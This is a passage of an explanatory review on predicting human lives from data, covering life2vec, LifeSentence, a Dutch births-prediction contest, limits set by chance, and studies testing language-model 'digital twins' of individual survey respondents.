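2. They picked out 30 percent of the code words, hid most of them and trained the model to fill them in. In one case in ten they also reversed or shuffled the events and trained the model to notice. From this the model learned, for instance, that the 59th income band belongs between the 58th and the 60th.
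3. They trained the model on a specific question, which was whether a person aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years after 1 January 2016.

The preprint *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) gives an accuracy of 78.8 percent. The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* describes the measure as *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivors that the model identified correctly, not the share of all people it judged correctly. Guessing that everyone will survive scores only 50 percent on this measure.

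The choice of test sample inflates the other scores. The researchers tested the model on a "semi-random" subsample of 100,000 people, on which random guessing had an F1 score of 0.13. Flagging people by coin toss gives a recall of 50 percent and a precision equal to the share of people who died, so an F1 of 0.13 implies that about 8 percent of the sample died. That is several times the usual four-year death rate at these ages, so people who died were presumably overrepresented in the sample.

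With that base rate, the published scores are consistent with a model that caught about 69 percent of the deaths and wrongly flagged about 12 percent of the survivors, with a precision of about 33 percent. If only 1 person in 100 died, which is closer to reality, the balanced accuracy would still be 78.8 percent, but precision would fall to about 6 percent, so roughly 17 of every 18 people flagged would survive. These figures are approximate because the researchers adjusted their scores for people whose fate they didn't know.

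In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, the health-policy researcher Christina Silcox says she wouldn't quit her job "and go to the Bahamas" because of such a forecast. She sees this as a limitation of the whole field rather than a fault in the team's methods. Savcisens and colleagues say in the supplement that they don't intend the model for judging specific individuals. The deaths they examined among people the model rated very safe came from two accidents, two cancers and a heart attack.

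Even so, life2vec did much better than simple models, which the best models for the Fragile Families data rarely managed. A model that used only age and sex had a balanced accuracy of 55.5 percent. The other comparisons help to show where the improvement came from:

| Model | Information used | Balanced accuracy | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life table | Age and sex | 55.5% | 0.06 |
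| Logistic regression | Counts of events | 63.9% | 0.15 |
| Simple neural network | Counts of events | 76.8% | 0.34 |
| Recurrent neural network | Events in order | 77.8% | 0.37 |
| life2vec | Events in order | 78.8% | 0.41 |

The Matthews correlation, which the researchers prefer, runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. On either measure, a neural network given only counts of each kind of event within a year achieved most of the improvement over the life table. Reading the events in order added less. For early death, at least, limited data and inflexible models seem to have weakened older methods more than ignoring order did.

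The approach worked less well for emigration. The F1 score was 0.13, against 0.05 for random guessing.

### Naming the next event

Few countries have registers like Denmark's, and a transformer trained from scratch needs data on a great many lives. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, avoided this problem by starting with Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model with 24 billion parameters that had already learned from ordinary text how apprenticeships, jobs, marriages and illnesses relate to one another. They wrote out the lives of 65,606 people in a long-running German survey as dated events in plain words, trained the model on four fifths of these lives, and tested it on the rest.

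In the main test, the model received a person's history up to some point and had to predict which of 20 types of event, such as a job change, a birth or a diagnosis, would come next, and at what age. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the strongest competing model.

| Model | Event type right | Type and age right | Average error in age when the type is right |
|---|---|---|---|
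| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 1.15 years |
| XGBoost | 58.2% | 15.0% | 1.78 years |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% | 2.22 years |
| Transformer trained only on the survey | 50.4% | 8.8% | 2.81 years |

LifeSentence was only slightly better than XGBoost at predicting what would happen next, but much better at predicting when. Liu and colleagues describe a threefold gain over the best baselines in getting both right, though the gain over XGBoost is about 2.4-fold. The transformer trained only on the survey was worse than logistic regression at predicting which event came next. So a design that can use the order of events doesn't help much without enough data or useful prior knowledge.

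Predicting which event comes next is easier than predicting whether an event will happen in a fixed period, because the model is given that there will be a next event. If the next event is a job change for 800 of 1,000 people and a birth for the other 200, someone who knows nothing about any of them can guess "job change" every time and be right 80 percent of the time. But if only 50 of the 1,000 will have any event in the coming year, that rule doesn't help identify them, and an employer, insurer or police force usually wants to know who they are.

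Some next events also follow almost automatically. Liu and colleagues note that the start of military service is nearly always followed by its end. Where the survey had no record of an earlier retirement, they entered retirement at 67, the statutory age, so the model partly learned a rule that the researchers had applied themselves. They included only people with at least ten recorded events.

Their other tests come closer to forecasting a fixed period. When LifeSentence predicted the events of one particular future year, it scored 0.43 for overlap with what happened, where 1 is a perfect match. Its predictions of when the next event of a given type would occur were off by 4.2 years on average. It correctly predicted death as the next event in 29.8 percent of cases, against 10.3 percent for XGBoost, and when it was wrong it nearly always predicted a diagnosis. Each forecast is a single sequence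 of events with no reliable estimate of its probability. Liu and colleagues say researchers must fix this before anyone applies the model to individuals.

Long stretches without change can raise scores for predicting events, just as staying in one place raises scores for predicting movement. Cabezas and Montorsi (2025), in *Life Sequence Transformer*, trained a model on 1.65 million Italian work histories. In their data, ten unbroken years at one firm become ten yearly events with nearly the same description. The model predicted the next code word correctly 62 percent of the time with no work history to start from and 70 percent of the time with ten years of it, so most of its accuracy did not depend on knowing the person's past.

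Delphi-2M, a model of disease, better addresses whether something will happen. Shmatko and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on the medical histories of about 400,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. It estimates how soon each of more than 1,000 diseases might occur, so it can give a person's risk over any chosen period. Among people of similar age and the same sex, its average AUC was about 0.76, which means that if one person will get a disease and another won't, the model ranks them the wrong way round about a quarter of the time. The average fell to about 0.70 for forecasts ten years ahead. When the researchers applied the model unchanged to 1.9 million Danes, the average was about 0.67.

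### Habits and decisions

Accuracy in these studies tends to be highest where people have the fewest decisions to make. Song and colleagues found that people were in their usual place for the hour about 90 percent of the time at night, and least often around lunchtime and in the early evening, when many were on the move. In another test of LifeSentence, Liu and colleagues inserted an event from someone else's life into a biography, and the model found it 94 percent of the time. The model was almost perfect at finding events in schooling and military service, which institutions schedule, and worst at finding relationship events such as marriages and divorces. Its forecasts were least accurate for people in their twenties, when many choose a career or a partner.

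There is good evidence that people have strong routines. A few months of location data are usually enough to predict where a person will be at three in the morning. Event histories also contain information about which events tend to follow others, and when. But a forecast of "no change" can be right almost every day and still fail on the day someone resigns, moves out or goes somewhere new.

None of these studies tested whether a model could predict a specific choice facing a specific person, such as whether to accept a job offer. Such choices may not be especially hard to predict for someone who knows what the person wants and what the alternatives are, but phone records, job histories and diagnoses seldom contain that information.

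## Whether more data would make lives predictable

The Danish researchers who built life2vec argued that accurate predictions about individuals are possible with detailed enough records, but Lundberg and colleagues expected low accuracy even with large datasets and complex algorithms. "More data" can mean either more people or more information about each person.

Data on more people can reduce only learning error, while new kinds of information can also reduce irreducible error. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) formalizes this distinction by dividing uncertainty due to ignorance into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only richer kinds of data would.

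### A contest to predict births

A Dutch contest called PreFer tested both ways of adding data. Using only information from 2020 or earlier, entrants predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 at the end of 2020 would have or adopt a child in the next three years (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey…*).

In the first phase, 147 researchers in 41 teams used a long-running household survey with more than 30,000 variables, covering health, work, relationships, values and plans for children. The organisers knew the outcome for only 1,382 people, and they gave the teams 987 of those outcomes and kept the other 395 for testing. In the second phase, 12 teams used government registers covering about 6 million people. The registers recorded incomes, jobs, education, addresses and partnerships, in some cases since the mid-1990s, and linked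 each person to relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates.

The best F1 score was 0.76 with the survey and 0.59 with the registers. Sivak and Stulp announced after the contest that Emily Cantrell and Hanzhang Ren had built both winning models. Each model combined many small decision trees and used at most about 100 variables, which Cantrell and Ren had picked by hand.

The register model had a precision of 55 percent and a recall of 64 percent, which gives the published score:

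F1 = 2 × 0.55 × 0.64 ÷ (0.55 + 0.64) = 0.704 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 0.59

Out of 1,000 residents, about 150 had a child. The model flagged about 175 people, of whom 96 had a child and 79 did not, and it missed the other 54 parents.

This is a good result for predicting a life outcome. The register model's R² was 0.35 and the survey model's was 0.53, compared with a median of 0.03 for the 484 outcomes in the American study, though that study looked six years ahead instead of three. Both models also did better than a simple model of the registers, which used age, sex, education, partnership and existing children and had an R² of 0.15.

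The winning register model had an R² of 0.35, compared with 0.15 for the simple model. R² is a fairer measure of the improvement than F1 because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. Sivak and colleagues note that the winning model's F1 score was three times the simple model's 0.19, but that comparison is too generous to the winning model. Its developers chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1, while the simple model flagged only people with at least a 50 percent chance of having a child, and few people have a chance that high.

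### A thousand survey answers against four million records

A model trained on about a thousand people in the survey had a much higher F1 score than one trained on four million people in the registers, but the scores aren't directly comparable. In the survey sample, 22 percent of people had a child, compared with 15 percent in the registers, and a higher base rate makes a high F1 score easier to get. Dropout made the survey's rate too high. The organisers knew the outcome for anyone who reported a birth in 2021 and then left the survey, but not for anyone who left after reporting no birth, so people without a new child were more likely to be missing.

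Sivak and colleagues corrected for this in two steps. They first used the registers to fill in missing outcomes in the survey model's training data, which lowered the model's score to 0.68. They then removed parents at random from the test group until its base rate was also 15 percent, and the score fell to 0.63. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.56 to 0.69, so the survey model may be no better than the register model on this measure.

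They also compared the two models on the same people, the survey's test group. The register model used records on four million people, but its forecasts were no better than those of the survey model, which used the answers of fewer than two thousand. The register model's mean squared error was 0.12 and the survey model's was 0.09, a difference too large to attribute to the small sample. The register model may have been at a slight disadvantage because it was trained on the whole population and not on the sort of people who join a survey and stay in it.

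Much of the survey's advantage over the registers came from two questions about people's intentions, which the registers don't record. One asked whether people thought they would have more children, and the other asked within how many years they hoped to have the next one. A simple model using only these answers had an F1 score of 0.64, and only 38 percent of the survey entries beat it. When the organisers removed everything about intentions, the best model's score fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The score of a model that had automatically searched all the recent variables fell from 0.71 to 0.54, so the other variables were a poor substitute for asking people what they planned.

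However, people's own hopes of having a child were far from perfect forecasts. In the test group, about a third of the people who hoped to have a child within three years did not have one. Of the people who did have a child, 42 percent had either not said that they hoped for one in that time or not answered.

### What more people and newer methods added

Sivak and colleagues retrained the winning register model on smaller samples to see how much the size of the registers mattered. Its F1 score was 0.50 with a sample the size of the survey's, and only 0.59 with the full four million people, a sample a few thousand times larger. Gains were marginal beyond about 100,000 people. For the survey model, gains were already small at about 1,000.

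Ordinary regression shows why such curves flatten. If a model has to estimate k quantities from n people, its expected squared error on new people is roughly

σ² × (1 + k/n)

where σ² is the irreducible error and σ² × k/n is the learning error. With 100 quantities and 1,000 people, learning error adds 10 percent to the total. With 100,000 people it adds 0.1 percent, so even a perfect sample of the whole world could improve the model by no more than that. More flexible models have more to learn and level off later, but the principle is the same.

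The flat curve therefore applies to one model and its 100 or so variables. Sivak and colleagues acknowledge that a method using more of the registers might still be improving at four million people. One of their experiments provides weak evidence for this. When they gave the survey model the register model's forecast for each person as an extra variable, the survey model's score rose from 0.63 to 0.68. When they limited the register model to variables that the survey also had, its forecasts didn't help if it was trained on 50,000 or 500,000 people, but raised the score to 0.65 if it was trained on nearly four million. The rest of the gain came from information that only the registers contained. These differences are small and come from a test group of about 400 people, so they may not appear in other groups.

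Cantrell, Ren and others examined the question separately in *More data, modest gains* (2026). Cantrell and colleagues cite that study in their paper on the 484 outcomes when they say that larger samples bring diminishing returns, and that flexible models may have a bigger advantage over simple ones in large registers than in surveys. The study is not an independent check on the births contest, because Cantrell and Ren built the contest's winning models.

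Liu and colleagues suggest that conventional methods may have limited accuracy because they ignore the order of events. The contest also tested this idea. One team trained a transformer similar to life2vec on about 19 million life sequences. Another turned the register data into short written biographies, which it called "books of life", and used them to fine-tune Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Both models had an F1 score of 0.57, slightly below that of the decision trees.

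The language model's score is less impressive than it looks, because the team attributes it mainly to one sentence in each biography that gave the forecast of a separate decision-tree model. A version without that sentence did worse in the team's own tests. But the contest also put the method at a disadvantage, since the secure computer that held the registers limited the team to about three pages per person, and Llama 3.1 was a small model even in 2024. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a leading model of late 2026 could do with a person's complete record.

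The similarity of the models' errors is better evidence that the data were the main limit. The top five register models all missed the same 21 percent of people who had a child. The organisers averaged the models' predictions, trained a new model on them, and pooled their variables, but none of these approaches beat the best single model. The winning model's recall was highest for people whose child arrived at the start of 2021, many of whom must have been expecting in 2020, and it fell over the three years that followed.

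### A ceiling from reproductive biology

For most life outcomes, nobody can say how much of the remaining error is chance. Births are unusual because medical researchers have measured how long couples take to conceive and how often pregnancies fail. Sivak and colleagues used these figures to simulate a population in which they knew exactly what was chance:

1. They took the age, partnership status and intentions of 1,231 women in the survey, and drew from them repeatedly to make up an artificial population.
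2. They assumed that everyone who had a partner and wanted a child within three years started trying at once. Each of these simulated people had a monthly chance of conceiving, which depended on her age and on a level of fertility assigned at random. Each pregnancy could end in a loss, with a probability that depended on age.
3. They gave some births, at random, to people with partners who did not want a child, to represent contraceptive failure. People without partners had no births.
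4. They trained a model to predict the simulated births from age, partnership and intentions, and tested it on simulated people it had not seen.

Since nothing else affected who had a child, the model's errors came from chance, and its F1 score is an estimate of the ceiling.

In a simplified example, a couple who want a baby within 36 months must conceive in about the first 27. If their monthly chance of a conception that leads to a birth is 20 percent, they will almost certainly succeed, since their chance of failing is 0.8²⁷, or about 0.2 percent. If it is 5 percent, their chance of failing is 0.95²⁷, or about 25 percent, so two couples with the same plans and the same 5 percent monthly chance can easily end up with different outcomes by chance.

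The ceiling depends most on how many births are assumed to result from contraceptive failure. About 17 percent of Dutch births are unplanned. If all of these result from random failures, no model can predict them, so recall can't be much higher than 83 percent. If failures account for only 1 percent of births, recall can reach 98 percent. Precision is about 91 percent in both cases.

| | Survey | Registers |
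|---|---|---|
| Best F1 score in the contest | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Ceiling if 17% of births result from contraceptive failure | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Ceiling if 1% do | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Share of the gap between the best score and 1 that simulated chance accounts for | 25–58% | 10–29% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because F1 scores don't divide into parts as neatly as squared errors do.

The gap between the scores and the ceilings, especially for the registers, leaves room for lives to become more predictable, but closing it would be hard. The survey model would have to raise its recall from 66 percent to at least 83 percent without losing precision. Over all the rounds of the contest, the best recall among high-precision entries rose by only 8 percentage points.

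The register ceiling of 0.88 to 0.96 comes from a simulated model that is given everyone's intentions, which the registers don't record. The best score an algorithm could reach with the registers as they are is therefore lower, possibly not far above 0.59, but the simulation can't determine it.

Pessimists can point to the ceiling, which shows that a forecaster who knew everyone's plans would make errors even if everyone stuck to them. Sivak and colleagues think they have set the ceiling too high, partly because real couples delay, separate or change their minds. In the simulation, about nine in ten of the people predicted to have a child have one, whereas only two in three of the survey members who hoped for a child within three years did. Some of these survey members, though, had no partner in 2020, so the simulation would not have predicted a child for them. The researchers also used fairly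 high estimates of the monthly chance of conceiving, and left out the luck involved in meeting a partner, staying healthy or keeping a job.

Other assumptions could make the ceiling too low. Genes and exposure to pollution may explain part of the variation in fertility and pregnancy loss that the simulation treats as random. Unplanned births are also partly predictable, because whether people use contraception, and use it correctly, varies with age, education and income, which a model can take into account. Of 337 partnered women in the survey who said they expected no more children, 12 had one within three years, but nobody knows how many of the 12 had changed their minds.

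### Chance or missing information

Yan and Rahal, who object to calling error irreducible, co-wrote the births paper with many others. Their standard for a final limit requires perfect measurement and a perfect model. The simulated ceiling doesn't meet that standard because it depends on current biological knowledge and the contraceptives people use today.

Sivak and colleagues accept that part of what they simulated as chance may reflect missing knowledge. But they say filling that gap would take data nobody is likely to have, such as the biological conditions in a particular menstrual cycle or events inside individual cells. They conclude that much of this variation is "likely irreducible in practice", even if it isn't truly random.

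But the practical argument covers only biology. Most of the gap below the ceiling has other causes, and some of the information that might narrow it already exists. The organisers excluded data on medical prescriptions, treatments and healthcare costs as too sensitive. Prescription records might show who had stopped taking the pill, and private messages might show which couples were discussing having a baby. The contest therefore doesn't show how well a government or company with access to such data could predict births. However, much of that information would appear only shortly before a pregnancy, so it would probably help more with predicting next year's births than those three years away.

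There is an older dispute about whether enough information would remove all uncertainty about people. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) divide prediction error into a part due to inadequate data or models and a part inherent in the system. More information can reduce the first part, as it does for the path of a comet, but not the second, which is why records of earlier rolls don't help anyone predict a fair die. They studied how widely posts spread on Twitter and argued that even unlimited data would leave predictions well short of certainty. Their study was about posts rather than lives, but many life outcomes also depend on how other people respond, such as which of two similar applicants an employer chooses.

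Events known to be random provide more direct evidence of luck than low prediction scores do. *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course* (Van de Rijt, Sage and colleagues, 2026) connects research on unpredictable lives with thousands of estimates of how random events affect people. If a school gives out its last places by lottery and the winners go on to earn more, luck has changed their lives, and we know this without having to guess what a better survey would have found. Such studies measure the average effect of one kind of event, so they don't show how much of the variation between lives is due to luck. They do show that some of the missing information did not exist when a forecaster would have needed it. Researchers can add a lottery result to a child's file after the draw, but they could not have used it in a forecast made the year before.

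## Whether a language model can stand in for a particular person

In the births contest, much of the survey's advantage over government registers came from asking people what they planned. A *digital twin* is meant to supply such answers without asking the person. It is a language model given one person's data and instructed to answer as that person would. The fine-tuned model in the births contest forecast a single event, but a twin can respond to any question put in words, including ones the person has never been asked.

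Most twins require no training of the model. Researchers build and test them in three steps:

1. They interview the person or give them a long questionnaire, and hold some answers back for testing.
2. They paste the rest into the model's prompt and tell the model to imitate this person.
3. They add a question with its answer options, and compare the model's reply with the answer they held back.

Every person's twin runs on the same model, and only the text in the prompt differs. A twin's reply therefore draws on what the model has learned about people in general as well as on the person's file, and a correct reply doesn't show which of these it came from.

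### Two encouraging results

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built AI twins of 1,052 Americans. Each person spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and opinions. The researchers gave GPT-4o each transcript, roughly 6,500 words long, and had it answer 177 questions as that person would. The questions came from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes and behaviour for decades. The twins' answers matched the real people's 69 percent of the time. When the people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 81 percent of their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's best-known result, a relative accuracy of 85 percent.

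Suppose Maria answers 100 questions and two weeks later gives the same answer to 80 of them. Her AI twin matches 68 of her original answers. Its relative accuracy is 68 ÷ 80 = 85 percent, although it got 32 of the 100 questions wrong. Dividing by 80 is reasonable because Maria isn't perfectly consistent herself. But a twin can score well with very little information about a person. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71 percent, so the two-hour interview added 14 percentage points.

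Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published a similar dataset, *Twin-2K-500*. Their 2,058 American participants answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers held back the answers to a pricing study and a set of classic experiments on judgment, and had GPT-4.1-mini predict them from each person's other answers. The predictions were 72 percent accurate, or 88 percent as accurate as people were at matching their own answers when asked again.

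This score gives partial credit. If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 83 percent. Random answers score 59 percent on average, so the twins were slightly more than halfway from random answers to people's own consistency of 82 percent.

### Nineteen new studies

A larger team, most of them also at Columbia University, then invited the same participants to take part in 19 new studies. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. New questions make a better test because a language model may have read about the classic experiments during training. The twins ran on GPT-4.1 and had everything the participants had answered before. The researchers compared them with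 versions that had less information:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins were not significantly more accurate than twins given only demographic facts, and their accuracy was only 1.4 points higher than that of a model given no personal information. The correlation improved more, but a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.04. With an R² of 0.04, the typical error is about 2 percent smaller than if the model had guessed the average.

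Changing the model didn't help much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers. The best correlation, 0.23, came from the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero.

### Correlating across questions or across people

Park and colleagues had reported correlations as high as 0.78 for personality, but they calculated them differently. The table below uses invented numbers to show how much the method can affect the correlation. Three people rate four statements from 0 to 10, and each cell gives the person's answer followed by the twin's.

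| Statement | Ana | Ben | Carla | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My family is important to me | 9 / 8 | 10 / 9 | 8 / 9 | 0 |
| I enjoy my work | 7 / 6 | 5 / 6 | 6 / 7 | 0 |
| Taxes should be higher | 5 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 0 |
| I trust advertisements | 2 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 0 |
| **Correlation across questions** | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | |

Every twin is within one point on every question, so each has an accuracy of 90 percent. Down each column, the twins' answers correlate almost perfectly with the people's, because almost everyone cares more about their family than about advertisements, and the twins reflect that. The correlation along each row is zero, so the twins' answers can't be used to tell who enjoys work most or who trusts advertisements least. Ana's twin gives exactly Carla's answers, and Carla's twin gives Ana's.

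The correlation across people measures how well a model tells individuals apart. A campaign that wants to know which voters it can persuade, or an employer who wants to know which applicant will stay, is comparing people on one question. A model with a high correlation across questions can predict that a particular voter would rather hear about her family than about taxes, but an ordinary poll would suggest the same.

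Park and colleagues revised their study in November 2026, using Claude Opus 5.5, and reported correlations both within each person and across people. For twins made from interviews, the correlation for personality traits was 0.83 within each person and 0.56 across people. For choices in five economic games, it was 0.48 within each person and 0.11 across people. People's own choices in those games, made two weeks apart, correlated at 0.44 across people, so their inconsistency explains only part of the 0.11 result.

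### Giving everyone the average answer

If a twin's accuracy comes mostly from knowledge of people in general, a rule that ignores the individual should do about as well. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested this by predicting that each person would give the average of other participants' answers to the same question. On the Twin-2K-500 data, this rule had a relative accuracy of 92.6 percent, against 89.0 percent for the twins, calculated the same way. The rule also beat the twins in the mega-study, and it beat language models in two other datasets.

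The rule relies on other people's answers to the question, which the twins didn't have, so it can't predict answers to a question nobody has answered yet. But it shows that a relative accuracy of around 90 percent is no evidence that a model can tell one person from another.

Most of what the twins missed was lasting differences between people rather than erratic answering. Ahn and colleagues checked this with questions that the participants had answered twice, measuring how far each person's answers deviated from the average. About 61 percent of the variation in these deviations was stable over about four weeks. The twins' predictions accounted for about 5 percent of the variation, even with the most favourable rescaling.

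Nearly nine tenths of this stable variation was specific to particular questions, as when someone dislikes a food that most people enjoy. Only a small part came from some people giving higher answers in general. The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific variation, whereas a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent.

Part of the problem is that the files contain too little relevant information. When Peng and colleagues trained a conventional model on the same files and 650 people's actual answers to each new question, the correlation across people between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as such a model trained on about 180 people's answers, even though they were given none of those answers. But the twins also left some information unused. On the Twin-2K-500 data, a simple regression that could learn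 from other participants' answers accounted for 15 percent of the deviations, three times as much as the twins did.

Digital twins can reproduce a group's behaviour without predicting how its members differ. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 12 of the Twin-2K-500 experiments. One tests whether people take more risks when a choice is worded in terms of losses. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. But among people who had read the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028.

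### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues named five ways in which the twins' answers differed systematically from people's.

*Insufficient individuation* means that the twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.25 from the answer of the person it represented, but by only 0.18 from the answer of a model with no personal data. Too little variation is a serious fault in a simulated population, but it is partly sensible in a forecast for one person, since anyone with little relevant information should guess close to the average.

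*Stereotyping* means relying on demographic categories. The full twins were just 0.13 away from twins given only demographic facts, so hundreds of further answers had changed them very little. *Representation bias* means that accuracy differs between groups. It was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

The *ideological biases* went beyond partisanship. Compared with the answers of their human counterparts, the twins' answers showed more trust in other people, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and less concern that targeted advertising invades privacy.

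*Hyper-rationality* means that the twins were too well informed and too logical. In one of Toubia and colleagues' experiments, people saw a high or low number before estimating how many African countries are in the United Nations, and their estimates shifted towards that number. Nearly 99 percent of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. Another question was whether to take a vaccine with a 5 percent risk of death to protect against a flu that kills 10 percent of patients. About 45 percent of people refused it, but only 4 percent of twins did.

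In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated these experiments with newer DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma models and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy was again between 68 and 72 percent. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Among the five models with reported vaccine refusal rates, the rates ranged from 0.2 to 9.4 percent. Most models reproduced between 5 and 7 of 16 known effects on human judgment, but DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11.

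Zhang and Ma also checked whether each question on a personality test is related to its trait in the same way for twins and people, as psychologists do before comparing scores between groups. Twins with relevant information usually reproduced at least part of the grouping of questions into five traits, but no model met the stricter requirement that each question be as closely tied to its trait in twins as in people. The same neuroticism score may therefore mean different things for a twin and a person.

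### What a newer model changed

The revised study by Park and colleagues is the most favourable evidence for twins. Peng and colleagues had objected that nobody outside the original team could tell how far the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The revision dropped 27 questions that resembled ones in the interview, leaving 150. It also compared two generations of model on the same people:

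| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 79.5% |

The newer model added about 4 points, while the interview and survey answers together added about 12. Given both sets of answers, Opus 5.5 closed roughly two thirds of the gap between guessing from demographics and the consistency of people's own answers. It matched a conventional model trained on about 840 other people's answers to each question.

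These twins also reflected differences between people. On questions with ordered answers, the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones was 0.64, compared with 0.76 for people's own answers two weeks apart. The method adjusts for coarse answer options, which raises the figure, but probably not by enough to explain the difference from the mega-study's 0.20.

A likelier explanation is that the files had more to do with the questions. The twins had the person's other answers to the same survey, and the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For instance, a model can infer that someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Twin-2K-500 data, where the twins recovered roughly a quarter of people's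 specific differences on questions about government policy but only about 1 percent on the other questions.

Several of the distortions also shrank. Opus 5.5 twins with both kinds of information matched their person's answers 73 percent of the time and those of a model with no personal data 64 percent of the time, so they were no longer closer to the generic answers. The twins' accuracy varied by education and income no more than people's own consistency did. Their hyper-rationality in the economic games did not decrease.

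Those games are the closest the study comes to real behaviour, because players could win money by deciding how much to share, send or contribute. The twins' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the information provided. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Adding two hours of a person talking about their life improved the twins' predictions of survey answers but not of choices in the games.

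Wang and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion after testing six newer models, including GPT-5.4, on how much Democrats and Republicans exaggerate each other's hostility. Newer models and richer information improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a study would need.

### A model trained on experiments

Most digital twins use a general-purpose model. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) instead fine-tuned one, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on human behaviour from a collection of psychology experiments called Psych-101. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), Psych-101 records more than 10 million successive choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments.

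Critics accept that Centaur predicts such choices well, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls its performance on a benchmark of human behaviour remarkable. They dispute Binz and colleagues' proposal that the model could be a step towards a unified theory of the mind because it behaves like people across many tasks. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, since it provides no mechanism for how people think and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from humans.

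That is a strong objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but forecasting doesn't require one. It matters more whether training on experiments helps predict what a particular person will do in an unfamiliar situation. Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as the basis for their twins, and it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that its older base model, their formatting or the unfamiliar tasks may explain this, so the result is weak evidence of how well the approach could work with a newer model.

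### The market for simulated people

Investors expect a great deal from this technology. Peng and colleagues cite reports that Simile, a company based on Park and colleagues' work, raised $100 million and that Aaru, which also sells synthetic research, raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion. Three of the revised study's authors co-founded Simile and a fourth owns equity in it. They state that the design, data collection and first analyses predate the company, while the revisions came later.

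These sums show that investors expect simulated people to sell. Investors could expect this without believing that a twin can predict an individual, because market researchers mostly want to know what a group thinks, and twins can be wrong about every individual in a group and still get the average right. But even the averages were rough in the mega-study. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer was about as accurate as the average from a survey of ten real people. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, the best-informed twins exaggerated the effects of experiments about fivefold.

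Other proposed uses, such as a digital twin that negotiates, works or goes on dates on someone's behalf, do require the model to match that particular person. There is little published evidence to judge such products by. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used simulated respondents, and only six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. None of the six checked whether the model did better than predicting the average answer for everyone.

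## Three explanations of why predictive systems spread

Investors can fund companies that simulate people without believing that a digital twin can predict any one person. Organisations may likewise buy predictions about real people without believing that they can predict any one person. Governments, banks and employers use such predictions to decide whom to investigate for child maltreatment, whom to lend to and whom to hire, according to *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a blog post by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan.

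There are three main explanations for why organisations adopt predictive systems. They may believe that the predictions are more accurate than they are. They may have good reason to think that even poor predictions are better than the human judgment they replace. Or a score may be useful to them whether or not it is accurate. Publishing accuracy figures should stop bad systems from spreading if mistaken belief is the main cause, but it would make little difference if the organisations never cared about accuracy.

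### Belief that prediction works

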